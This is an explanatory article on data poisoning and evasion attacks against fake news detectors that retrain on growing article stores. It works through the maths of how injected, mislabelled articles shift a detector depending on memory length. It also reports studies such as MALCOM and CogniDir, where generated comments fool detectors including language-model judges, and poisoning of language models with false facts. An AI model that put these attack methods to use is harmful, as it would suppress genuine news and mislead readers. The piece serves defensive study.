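# Data poisoning of fake news detectors that keep retraining on new and old articles

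## What these detectors do and what poisoning means

A fake news detector is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. It takes a news article and returns a probability p that the article is fake. Most detectors learn from articles already labeled "fake" or "genuine". Because the news keeps changing, operators often retrain them on a growing store of articles. Data poisoning means influencing a model by adding to or altering its training data.

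Suppose a local newspaper correctly reports that a water company has found bacteria in a reservoir. A social network's detector gives the report p = 0.2, and the network leaves it up. Over the following weeks, someone publishes a batch of other articles that resemble the report in wording and tone, and these enter the detector's store under the label "fake". After the operator retrains the detector, the report gets p = 0.7 and the network flags it, although its text hasn't changed. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of attack and tests it on artificial data. The method appeals to attackers because almost anyone can publish articles, even without the access, which few people have, to edit the newspaper's report.

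### From text to verdict

A content-based detector works mainly from the article itself, first turning the text into a list of numbers called features. *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019) uses 99 features from the body of each article, 97 from its title, and one for whether the outlet had a Wikipedia page. They include counts of quotations and of words in capitals, measures of reading difficulty and emotional language, and the number of places and dates mentioned. A simpler method is to count words. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems* (Batool, Canino and colleagues, 2024) uses raw word counts for one model and, for others, counts that give less weight to words common across all documents.

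None of these numbers measures whether a claim is true. In *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) replaced the company's name with "Apple" throughout a genuine article about Walmart. The score from Fakebox, a detector that judges mostly by language, changed by 0.0073. Such a detector learns a statistical association between ways of writing and labels, so control over the labelled examples matters a great deal.

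Logistic regression is the simplest method for learning that association, and Siciliano and colleagues note that many more advanced systems use it as their last stage. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the sum into a probability:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Positive weights count towards "fake" and negative weights towards "genuine". The detector labels an article "fake" when p exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, though an operator who worries about flagging genuine news can set it higher.

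For example, a toy detector might have two features, exclamation marks (weight 0.8) and attributed quotations (weight −0.6), with b = 0. An article with two quotations and no exclamation marks gets z = −1.2, so p = 0.23 and the detector classifies it as genuine.

Training finds the weights. It needs a measure of how far p lies from the label y, which is 1 for fake and 0 for genuine, and for logistic regression the usual measure is the log loss, also called cross-entropy:

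L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For the toy article the loss is 0.26 if its label reads "genuine" and 1.46 if its label reads "fake". To reduce the loss, the training algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, derive a short expression for it:

gradient = (p − y)x

The corresponding term for b is p − y. Each example therefore changes the weights in proportion to its own features and to the detector's error on it. The toy article's error is 0.23 if it is labeled "genuine" and −0.77 if it is labeled "fake", so the "fake" label changes the weights more than three times as much, in the opposite direction. Examples whose labels contradict the model's current predictions change it most, and the formula is the same for false and correct labels.

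Horne and colleagues used a random forest rather than a logistic regression. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient of this form, but it also learns only from labelled examples.

### Training once, continuously or at intervals

A static model trains once and is never updated. Horne and colleagues' baseline trained on two weeks of articles from February 2018 and classified everything published up to November with the same decision trees. An attacker can't poison such a model after training, but its performance declines as the news becomes less like the articles it trained on.

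Online learning in the strict sense, as Jurafsky and Martin define it, handles its input example by example. After each one the algorithm takes a small step against the gradient:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, one copy of the toy article labeled "fake" raises the detector's p for that article from 0.23 to 0.31. One copy with the correct label would have lowered it to 0.21. The algorithm can then discard the example. Its effect remains only in the weights, where later examples may undo it.

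Periodic retraining keeps the examples. At intervals the operator fits the model to a store of old and new articles, choosing the weights that make the average loss over all n of them as small as possible. For a plain logistic regression this happens where the individual gradients cancel out:

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0

The fitted weights thus balance the pulls of all the stored articles. The log loss of logistic regression is convex, so it has no false valleys where training could get stuck, and a full refit depends only on which articles are in the store, not the order in which they arrived. An injected article pulls on the weights at every retraining until it drops out of the detector's memory, the span of past data that each retraining uses.

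Research on poisoned fake news detectors deals mostly with periodic retraining, although researchers call this "online" learning. Horne and colleagues refitted a random forest every week on the last two, four or eight weeks of articles, or on everything collected so far. Siciliano and colleagues add new articles to the historical ones before each model update. Results about models that learn from one example at a time may not apply to these detectors.

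### Poisoning and evasion

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model so that it gives the wrong answer.

Most attacks on fake news detectors in the literature are evasion attacks, usually by the author of the fake article. Batool and colleagues illustrate the crudest kind with a false claim about garlic and the coronavirus in which "@" replaces some of the letters. Horne and colleagues describe a subtler attack, in which a site pastes genuine news text at the foot of a false article in a colour that blends into the background, so that software collects the text but readers don't see it. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) addresses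 a more recent concern, that a language model can rewrite a fake article in a different emotional tone to get it past a detector.

Some poisoning attacks are meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early example, researchers built training emails that were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter began to block legitimate messages. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's verdict on a few chosen items and need not affect the others. The reservoir report is one such target article.

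The attacker's aim affects how much data they must poison and how likely they are to be caught. According to NIST, an attacker who flips labels to cause general damage may need to poison a large percentage of the samples, whereas one who controls labels and wants to affect a single target can insert several samples with the wrong label. General damage also shows up in the operator's routine performance figures, while targeted damage is much harder to see. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

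### An untouched article and a hostile comment

An attacker can make a detector misjudge an article without editing the article or poisoning the detector. Some detectors take readers' comments as input alongside the article, since comments often help to expose false stories. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this by writing comments, which requires a user account but no access to the article.

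MALCOM is a text generator that writes a comment word by word, conditioned on the article. Its training rewards comments that resemble real ones in style and stay close to the article's headline, so that moderators and filters don't remove them. Training also passes each comment, together with the article, through a fake news detector and adjusts the generator until the detector outputs the label the attacker wants. This method uses gradients too, but they change the generator, and the detector's weights stay fixed.

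In one example, a detector correctly classified a genuine Guardian story from June 2018. Le and colleagues then added a single generated comment, "he's a conservative from a few months ago", and the detector labelled the story fake. Across two collections of stories from social media, attacks that aimed to make genuine news look fake succeeded about 92% and 95% of the time. Attacks that aimed to pass fake news off as real succeeded 94% of the time on average, and still about 90% of the time against detectors whose inner workings the attacker didn't know.

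These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The main tests assumed a newly published article on which the hostile comment was the only one, and the attacker and the detector shared the same training data. The detectors were also mediocre, with accuracies between 0.61 and 0.78. Even so, the steering clearly mattered. On one of the two collections, it raised the rate at which the generator produced the desired verdict from 43% to 98%.

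Later detectors have the same weakness. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) had language models write comments that distorted facts, muddled the logic or played on emotions. They measured the effect by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed fakes and false alarms. On a set of Chinese microblog posts, the comments lowered the score of dEFEND, a detector that MALCOM had also fooled, from 0.90 to 0.73. Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model used directly as a judge, fell from 0.83 to 0.28. Training on hostile comments brought another detector, GenFEND, from 0.58 back up to 0.87 but hardly helped dEFEND, which reached 0.75. The test set held only 182 posts, so small differences mean little, but Qwen's fall is far too large to be noise.

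All of this is evasion, because the attack changes the detector's input, not the detector itself. If a moderator deletes the comment, the old verdict returns, and the comment doesn't affect verdicts on other articles unless the operator later uses the thread as training data. Poisoning changes the detector's weights, so there is nothing on the target's page to delete. To reverse it, the operator has to find the injected samples among all the others and retrain without them, or wait until they age out of the training data.

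### Counting the errors

With "fake" as the positive class, a false positive is a genuine article that the detector flags, like the reservoir report, and a false negative is a fake article that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of genuine articles that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of fake articles that it misses.

False positive and false negative rates can both be high without an attack. Zhou and colleagues ran Fakebox on 6,335 articles, about half of them fake. Excluding the 978 on which it was unsure, it flagged 1,477 of 2,636 genuine articles, a false positive rate of 56%, and missed 537 of 2,721 fakes, or 20%. Many of the wrongly flagged articles didn't read like professional journalism. A genuine article flagged as fake is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. To identify poisoning, one also has to know how the detector judged the same article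 before the suspect data was added.

With a higher threshold on p, the detector flags fewer genuine articles but misses more fakes. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake article scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine articles score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so ROC AUC is 0.75.

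Horne and colleagues report most of their results as ROC AUC, which can fail to reveal poisoning for two reasons. First, it depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack raised the constant b and changed nothing else, every p would go up and more genuine articles would cross the threshold, but ROC AUC would stay the same. Second, it is an average over all pairs of articles. In a test set with 1,000 genuine articles, one of them could move from the lowest score to the highest and ROC AUC would fall by no more than 0.001, so a targeted attack can succeed completely without visibly changing the figure that operators watch.

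## Why a detector has to be retrained as the news changes

A detector learns from past articles and judges new ones, so its accuracy depends on how closely the new ones resemble the old. Machine learning researchers call a change in the data over time concept drift. Let p_t(x, y) be the joint distribution of features and labels at time t, meaning how often each combination of features x and label y occurs among the articles of that time. Horne and colleagues use the standard definition, under which drift has occurred between times t0 and t1 if, for at least one x,

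p_t0(x, y) ≠ p_t1(x, y)

The joint distribution is a product of two factors:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(y | x) · p_t(x)

Here p(x) is the share of articles that have features x, and p(y = 1 | x) is the share of those articles that are fake. Either can change without the other. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 articles in January mention a certain virus and half of those are fake, so that p(x) = 0.03 and p(y = 1 | x) = 0.5. If 200 of every 1,000 articles mention the virus by March and half of those are still fake, only p(x) has changed, rising to 0.2. If instead 30 of every 1,000 articles still mention the virus in March but 24 of those are fake, p(x) is the same and p(y = 1 | x) has risen to 0.8.

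### New subjects and changed answers

A change in p(x) alone is called virtual drift. The Covid-19 pandemic caused a lot of it. *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (2022), a study of detectors for Covid-19 misinformation, lists its forms in text: new words appear, old ones drop out, and some words gain new meanings. The correct labels for older articles don't change, but the detector still gets worse because it now has to judge kinds of articles it has hardly seen. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, distinguish two cases. In the first, a subject that was rare in the training data becomes common, and the rough rule the model learned for it is no longer good enough. In the second, the subject is new and the model has no rule for it.

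A change in p(y | x), or real drift, is harder to deal with because the labels on old examples become wrong. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that the government had announced a peak in influenza and a second wave of a new pneumonia. The same wording was genuine in 2021 and fake in 2023. A detector given only the text can't classify both correctly, and every 2021 copy in its store pulls it towards the wrong answer for 2023. The contradiction arises largely because the word "currently" in the report refers to a different time in each year. If the features included the date, the two reports would be different inputs and the contradiction would disappear.

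With source-level labels, where every article takes the rating of its outlet, real drift happens when an unreliable outlet starts to publish proper news or a reliable one stops. Horne and colleagues expected this to be less common than changes in topic, names and style.

Labels can also change within days, as evidence comes in. For *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them. Human reviewers then decided what a reader could have concluded from the evidence available at different dates. The share of ambiguous claims was 84% three days before the headline date, 36% on the date itself and 34% three days later. By then it was close to the third of claims that the model had written to be ambiguous. An operator who labels articles one by one therefore has to either wait a little before labelling or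 correct some labels afterwards.

Some drift is deliberate, because people who spread false stories know that detectors exist and change their writing to get past them, according to the review *Advanced Machine Learning Techniques for Fake News (Online Disinformation) Detection* (2021). The review also found that most papers on fake news detection ignored the fact that news arrives as a stream. Horne and colleagues expected certain features of misinformation to change very little despite such evasion. In their view, an unreliable site would have to hire editors or build software to write like a mainstream newspaper, and it would lose some of the simple, emotional language that attracts its readers.

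### How fast a detector goes out of date

To measure the decline, Horne and colleagues used about 158,500 articles from 48 outlets covering US politics, published over the 40 weeks from 1 February to 6 November 2018. This period included the Kavanaugh hearings and the midterm election campaign. Sixteen of the outlets were mainstream (such as Reuters and CNN), sixteen were unreliable (such as Infowars and Natural News) and sixteen were biased (such as Daily Kos and RedState). Horne and colleagues trained two random forests on hand-made text features from the first two weeks, one to separate mainstream from unreliable articles and the other to separate mainstream from biased ones. They then scored both models on each later week without retraining them.

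The first forest's ROC AUC fell from 0.94 on held-out articles from the training weeks to 0.87 after 38 weeks. The second's fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Horne and colleagues had expected a much faster decline, and they concluded that these features are fairly robust to changes in the news. The loss still matters. For the first forest, the chance that a random unreliable article scored below a random mainstream one rose from 6% to 13%.

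The stability came from combining many kinds of feature. A forest that used only the style of the article's body, such as its punctuation, quotations and parts of speech, also started at 0.94 on the unreliable outlets but fell to 0.74. On the biased outlets it lost only 0.05. Horne and colleagues suggest that the two differ because unreliable outlets often "break news", while biased ones mostly comment on it. They also saw a sharper drop near the end of the period and couldn't tell whether the midterm elections or ordinary drift had caused it.

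A second test suggests that part of the initial 0.94 came from familiarity with particular outlets. When Horne and colleagues left ten random outlets out of the training data and tested on those, the average started at 0.86 for unreliable news and 0.81 for biased news, and declined less than in the first test. Results for individual selections of outlets ranged from about 0.40, which is worse than chance, to 1.0.

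Horne and colleagues found that weekly retraining made up for the decline. By week 38, the retrained forests were ahead of the static ones by at most 0.08 for unreliable news and 0.07 for biased news. The 0.07 gain is larger than the 0.04 that the static forest had lost, so some of the benefit probably came from having more training data rather than from keeping up with the news. Retraining on the last eight weeks of articles worked nearly as well as retraining on all past articles.

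They also tried Dynamic Weighted Majority, a method that needs less computation. It keeps most of the forest and replaces only the trees that have begun to perform badly. It performed almost as well as full retraining but adapted slightly more slowly. Overall, they concluded that retraining "every so often" is enough.

Frequent updates are therefore not very urgent for this kind of detector. The static forest lost 0.07 over 38 weeks, or about 0.002 a week on average, so in normal times an operator could hold new articles back for a few weeks to check them and lose little performance. A sudden event could make the same delay more harmful. The result also depends on the features, which Horne and colleagues chose for being independent of topic. They didn't test neural networks or word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and they warned that deep learning might pick up topic-specific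 features that generalise less well.

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) contrasts periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule, with informed retraining, in which a program called a drift detector monitors the data and triggers an update when they change. Cossu and colleagues describe drift detectors that track the model's errors and others that compare incoming data with older data. Tracking errors requires correct labels for new articles, which may arrive late. Comparing the data can work without labels, but it would miss the pneumonia report, whose text never changed.

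### How much old news to keep

The operator also has to decide how far back the detector's training articles should go. Going back further gives the detector more examples, but more of them are out of date. The clearest figures on this trade-off come from a different task, sorting headlines by topic. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) built a benchmark from 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published under 41 categories between February 2012 and December 2017. They used it to test temporal aggregation, a defence in which models trained on different months vote on each prediction.

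Their classifier was a linear layer on top of RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model that turned each headline into 768 numbers. For every month from the 37th onwards, they trained it on the latest 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 months of headlines and tested it on the following month. The table shows the share of headlines it classified correctly with unpoisoned data.

| Training data | All 41 categories | World News | Politics | Travel | College |
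|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 54.09% | 59.00% | 62.13% | 52.30% | 42.30% |
| Latest 3 months | 53.77% | 46.59% | 57.52% | 56.65% | 49.30% |
| Latest 6 months | 53.47% | 36.79% | 55.36% | 59.46% | 51.68% |
| Latest 9 months | 53.43% | 31.39% | 54.31% | 61.63% | 54.20% |
| Latest 12 months | 53.15% | 25.56% | 53.96% | 62.26% | 57.28% |

Averaged across all categories, accuracy differs by less than one percentage point between the best and worst memory lengths. But individual categories can change much more. With twelve months of training data instead of one, accuracy on World News falls by more than half, while accuracy on Travel rises by ten percentage points. Wang and Feizi attribute the fall to drift and the rise to having more data.

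These numbers don't apply directly to fake news. Most of the 41 categories were in use for only part of the period, so some of the drift probably reflects changes in how HuffPost filed its stories. If editors used to file foreign stories under another heading, the classifier would learn the wrong category for them from older headlines. A fake news detector would face this kind of change in p(y | x) only if the labelling rules changed. The warning about averages still applies, though, because a memory that suits the detector overall may be much too long for one subject and too short for another.

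The choice can also depend on the model. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) reports tests on false claims by Jair Bolsonaro, the former president of Brazil, ordered by the month he made them. One set-up always trained on a six-month window, while the other started with six months and kept extending the span. PTT5, a Portuguese language model, did about equally well under both, but another, BERTimbau, gave less consistent results.

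### Forgetting and replay

Refitting a large neural network on years of articles every week takes a lot of computation. Continuing to train the existing network on the new articles alone takes less, but it leads to catastrophic forgetting. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the loss of previously learned information when a model takes in new data. Each new article changes the weights through the gradient (p − y)x. If the old articles are no longer in the training data, their gradients can't counteract changes that make the network worse at classifying them.

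A detector with a short memory also forgets, because it drops articles on purpose. This did little harm among the political outlets of 2018, but it does more when old rumours return, as they often do on social media. Sometimes the operator wants the detector to forget. Cossu and colleagues point out that a model shouldn't preserve old knowledge that new data contradict. The pneumonia report from 2021 is an example. A good updating method would keep what is still true and drop the rest, but the training algorithm has no direct way to distinguish the two.

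Researchers have three main remedies for forgetting. Replay stores a sample of old articles and mixes them into each round of new training. Regularisation restricts changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known example. Parameter isolation gives different parts of the network to different events, so that training on one doesn't overwrite another.

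*Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DAEDCMD, a detector for posts with text and images that relies on isolation. It has one small sub-network, or expert, that all events share, and separate experts for particular events. When new articles arrive, the system creates a new expert only if no existing one fits them well enough. The shared expert changes slowly, keeping 99% of its old value at each step. Another component tracks how the features of fake articles change from one period to the next and extrapolates that change to estimate what the next fakes will look like.

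The tests used three collections, each divided into four groups of related events, and the detector trained on the groups one after the other. On GossipCop, a set of 12,840 entertainment stories, four methods all forgot a good deal about the first group, even over this short sequence. By the end of training on the last group, accuracy on the first had fallen by 6.81 percentage points for DAEDCMD, 9.00 for LoRAMoE, another method based on experts, 9.49 for replay and 12.57 for EWC.

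The gains on new articles were smaller. When Wang, Li and colleagues added DAEDCMD to GAMED, a recent detector, accuracy rose from 84.28% to 86.21% on GossipCop, from 87.29% to 89.93% on posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and from 61.90% to 67.21% on posts from Twitter. Only about a fifth of the GossipCop stories are fake, so a program that labeled every story genuine would be around 80% accurate. The F1 score for GossipCop's fake stories rose from 59.61 to 60.62, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The improvement on Twitter is more convincing. When the researchers removed parts of DAEDCMD one at a time, removing the forecast of future fakes made the largest difference on Twitter.

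### Pairing a small model with a large one

New events bring a further difficulty, because at first hardly anyone has labelled the articles about them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Evolution*, address this with a system called C2EFND. It combines a small classifier based on RoBERTa with Llama3-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. For each new event the system goes through the following steps:

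1. It picks the posts that differ most from those already in its memory and asks people to label them.
2. It adds a new module to the large model and trains it on these posts and on facts from Wikipedia about the people and places they mention. The modules for earlier events stay frozen.
3. It trains the small model on the labelled posts, together with the large model's written reasons for its verdicts.
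4. Both models judge the remaining posts. If they agree and the small model's confidence is at least 0.85, the shared verdict becomes a training label. People label some of the posts on which confidence is lowest, and the cycle repeats for three rounds.

To limit forgetting, the small model minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_new + 1.0 · L_replay + 0.4 · L_distillation

L_new is the loss on labelled posts from the new event. L_replay is the ordinary log loss on stored posts from earlier events. L_distillation grows as the new model's outputs on those stored posts move away from the previous model's outputs, so it pulls the new model towards the earlier verdicts, whether or not they were right. The memory holds at most 400 posts. When it overflows, the system groups the posts into 400 clusters by meaning and keeps the post nearest the centre of each cluster. The system keeps only labels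 from people in the memory and deletes those produced by the models.

Tests of C2EFND used two collections of Twitter posts, each split into five events in order of time. Accuracy was measured on all five events after the last one. On Twitter16, C2EFND reached 88.2%, against 87.6% for the best competing method. On Pheme, which covers events such as the Ferguson unrest and the Germanwings crash, it reached 82.5%, second to the 83.2% of ARG, a detector that uses a language model's explanations. C2EFND, with a store of 400 posts, therefore did about as well as competing methods that retrained on all the earlier training data. The reduction in stored data was moderate, however, because training and validation used only a fifth of the posts, or roughly 1,160 for Pheme.

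C2EFND was the most accurate method on three of the five newly arrived events in Pheme and on all five in Twitter16. It may have helped that the posts the system labels for itself in step 4 come from the test set. The system had therefore already trained on the text of many of the posts used to score it, though not on their correct labels.

It is unclear how much replay contributed to this success, because the researchers never removed it on its own. Without distillation, final accuracy on Pheme fell by only 0.7 points, to 81.8%. It fell to 79.9% without the updates to the large model, and to 78.5% when the large model no longer saw similar labelled posts as examples. The self-made labels helped at first. On the first event in Twitter16, the small model improved from 80.2% in the first round to 88.1% in the third, then dropped to 86.7% in the fourth. The researchers attribute the drop to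 wrong labels that had entered the training data without any attacker being involved.

Llama3-8B performed poorly when given only the post and an instruction, with an accuracy of 61.0% on Twitter16 and 44.2% on Pheme. With updates and similar examples, its accuracy rose to about 70% on both datasets. Llama3-8B is a small model from 2024, so these scores are little evidence of what current models can do.

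A capable enough language model might not need retraining for each event if it received fresh evidence along with the article. LiveFact tests this ability, and its monthly updates make it unlikely that a model has already seen the answers in training. Models can answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous", and the best of the 22 models in the November 2025 round, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 72.4%.

Another way to supply current facts is to store them outside the model. The detector in *A Dynamic Knowledge Update-Driven Model with Large Language Models* (2025) consults a knowledge graph, a network of short statements that each link two things by a relation. It breaks an article into smaller questions and answers them in turn. If it judges the article to be true, it extracts new statements from the text and adds them to the graph, which it uses to judge later articles. This keeps the facts up to date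 without retraining the model, but if the detector mistakes a false article for a true one, it can add false statements to the graph.

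## The update cycle and the weight that injected articles gain

Injected articles reach a detector only through retraining, so an attacker's influence depends on which articles the operator collects and how long they stay in use. Siciliano and colleagues draw the process as a cycle of four steps that repeats at every update t. They call the pool of news in circulation D, the store of articles that the detector trains on d, and the detector f.

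| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. News arrives | The old pool D(t−1) and newly published articles | The new pool D(t) | Anyone who publishes |
| B. Poison enters | D(t) and the attacker's articles | D(t) with poisoned articles in it | The attacker |
| C. Collection | A subset of D(t) and the old store d(t−1) | The new store d(t) | The operator, whoever supplies the labels, and anyone who can guess how the operator chooses articles |
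| D. Update | d(t) and the old model f(t−1) | The new model f(t) | The operator |

The weights change only in step D, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker publishes articles and relies on the operator to carry them through step C. The figure shows no labelling step. In the attacks that Siciliano and colleagues simulate, the poisoned samples arrive with the wrong label, which assumes the attacker has a lot of control over the store.

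The figure also has no arrow from the model back to step C, although some detectors have such a link. C2EFND, for example, labels some of its own training posts, so a poisoned f(t−1) could mislabel articles that are then used in training f(t).

### All the news or a subset

The paper describes step C in two ways. In the figure, poisoned articles enter the pool, and the operator then collects a subset of it. In the text, the attacker's samples go directly into the store of collected data, d(t), without the operator selecting from them first, and the model trains on "all the aggregated data". That phrase may mean only d(t), since the figure's caption also uses "aggregated" for the store.

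Suppose 1,000 clean articles and 100 poisoned ones appear in a week. An operator who collects every article takes in all 100 poisoned ones, while one who collects a random tenth takes in 110 articles, of which about 10, give or take three, are poisoned. The poisoned share is still 9.1% on average, but the number of poisoned articles has fallen tenfold. Random sampling therefore weakens the attack only if the attack's effect depends on the number of poisoned articles and not just on their share.

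A selective rule can also change the attacker's share of the collected articles. An operator who collects only from approved outlets may take none of the attacker's 100 articles. If the operator looks for articles unlike those already stored, as C2EFND does, an attacker who writes about something new may raise that share far above a tenth. The attacker has to know or guess the rule if the operator takes a subset, but publishing many articles is enough if the operator takes everything.

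### How memory sets the poison share

Let c be the number of clean articles collected each week and M the memory in weeks. P(t) is the number of poisoned articles from the last M weeks, up to and including week t. If the operator retrains at the end of every week, then

poison share in week t = P(t) / (c · min(t, M) + P(t))

With unlimited memory, min(t, M) is just t, and P(t) counts every poisoned article since the first week.

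Suppose a detector collects 1,000 clean articles a week, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned ones in each of weeks 11 to 14 and then stops. If the detector keeps every article, in week 14 it trains on 14,000 clean articles and 400 poisoned ones, so 2.8% of its training data is poisoned (400 / 14,400). If it keeps only the last eight weeks of articles, the poisoned share is 4.8% (400 / 8,400), and if it keeps only the last four, 9.1% (400 / 4,400).

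| Week | Unlimited memory | Eight weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 16 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 18 | 2.2% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0 |
| 22 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |

With a short memory, the attack has a large but brief effect. With four weeks of memory, the poisoned share of the store starts to fall as soon as the attack stops and reaches zero in week 18. With eight weeks, it stays at 4.8% from week 14 to week 18 and reaches zero in week 22. With unlimited memory, the poisoned articles never leave. New clean articles dilute them at a slowing rate, and the poisoned articles still make up 1.0% of the store in week 40.

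The four-week and eight-week memories differ less in their totals than in their peaks. The poisoned articles' weekly shares add up to 37 percentage points with the four-week memory and 38 with the eight-week memory. The totals are close because doubling the memory roughly halves the weight of each poisoned article but also doubles the number of retrainings that include it. With unlimited memory, the total reaches 48 points by week 40 and is still growing by about one point a week.

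A verdict flips when the poison share p crosses the threshold, though, so the peak share can matter more than the total. Suppose a target article flips once the share reaches 5%. The detector with four weeks of memory misjudges it for three weeks, while those with eight weeks and unlimited memory never do. If 1% is enough, the four-week memory gives seven weeks of wrong verdicts, the eight-week memory eleven, and unlimited memory twenty-eight. The operator can't choose the best memory length without knowing the target's threshold, and usually doesn't know which article is the target.

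The 1.0% that remains in week 40 may still be enough for some targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that attacks on image classifiers were easy with 1% of the training data, and that differences between targets became important only when the share was smaller. The results may differ for news articles.

The longer a detector keeps old articles, the more poisoned articles an attacker needs. To reach a share s in a store with N clean articles, the attacker needs sN / (1 − s) poisoned ones. A 5% share takes about 210 poisoned articles in a four-week store, 420 in an eight-week store, and 2,100 in a store that has grown for forty weeks.

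### An older result on memory

The trade-off was known in computer security before anyone applied it to news. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that looks for malicious web requests. It averages all the requests in its training data and flags any new one further than a radius r from that average. To get a particular malicious request accepted, an attacker keeps sending requests that lie just inside the radius, and each one moves the average a little closer to the malicious request.

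Let n be the number of training requests at the start and i the number that the attacker has added. Measured in radii, the average moves by

unlimited memory: at most ln(1 + i/n)

fixed window of n requests: i/n

To move the average by one radius, the attacker needs at least 1.7n requests against a detector with unlimited memory and n against one with a window. Moving it by three radii takes at least 19n and 3n requests, respectively. Unlimited memory therefore adds little protection when the attacker's target is close to the normal data, but a great deal when it is distant. Kloft and Laskov point out that unlimited memory also defeats the purpose of updating.

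Both formulas assume that every new request comes from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of them, the expected shift in a windowed detector is at most ν / (1 − ν) radii, however long the attack continues. At 9.1%, the attacker's share of new articles in weeks 11 to 14, the limit would be a tenth of a radius. Limiting the attacker's share of the incoming data therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than unlimited memory does.

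The numbers don't apply to a fake news detector. The web detector uses no labels and doesn't learn from requests too far from its average. But an operator who trusts labels may accept a poisoned article no matter how extreme it is.

### After the last poisoned article has gone

Even when the poison share is zero, earlier poisoned articles can still influence the model unless the operator retrains it from scratch. An update that starts from the old weights keeps any changes the poison made to them at the start of training. It is unclear which method Step D uses, because the figure's caption mentions only that f(t−1) is updated to f(t).

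A language model can keep repeating false statements it was trained on, even after further training on other text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In one experiment they then trained the models for another 2,048 steps on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. After this, the models gave the false city for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the corresponding true statements did suppress the false answers.

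A detector that continues training from its old weights could behave the same way. Waiting for the poisoned articles to age out then wouldn't be enough, and the operator would need correctly labelled articles that resemble them. Replay could make matters worse if the sample of old articles included poisoned ones.

### Why share matters to a refitted model

For a logistic regression that the operator refits from scratch, the importance of share follows from the condition that the gradients cancel out. Write ε for the poison share and split the stored articles into clean and poisoned ones:

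(1 − ε) · [average of (p − y)x over clean articles] + ε · [average of (p − y)x over poisoned articles] = 0

If the store doubles in size but keeps the same composition, the fitted weights don't change. Poisoned articles affect the weights through their share of the store and their average pull on the weights, which depends on their content.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) show in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that for small ε, if the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, the fitted weights move in proportion to ε, but the loss on clean data rises only in proportion to ε². The clean model is at the minimum of the clean-data loss, where the loss is nearly flat, so a small change in the weights hardly raises it.

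In the worked example, lowering the injected articles' share from 4.8% to 1.0% would cut the shift in the weights to about a fifth and the added loss to about a twenty-third. So as the share falls, the attack's effect on the operator's overall performance figures shrinks much faster than its effect on the weights.

This result doesn't cover random forests, which have no smooth loss of this kind. It also didn't hold in language models that Halder and colleagues trained, where the damage to clean performance followed a fractional power of the poison share instead of the square. They suggest that rare, extreme data and limited training time are responsible.

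In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider a single target that the attacker doesn't alter. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean samples to classify this target correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N. The tolerable share is therefore about 1/n, whatever the size of the training set, and it is smaller for targets that are harder to learn.

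They proved this for several simple problems. In one, each of m possible inputs has its own unrelated label, so the learner has to memorise them all. Poisoning about 1/m of the training set is enough to break any defence for one chosen input, because the attacker has to outweigh only the samples of that input. The conjecture assumes an attacker who can remove clean samples as well as add poisoned ones, which is more power than someone who can only publish has.

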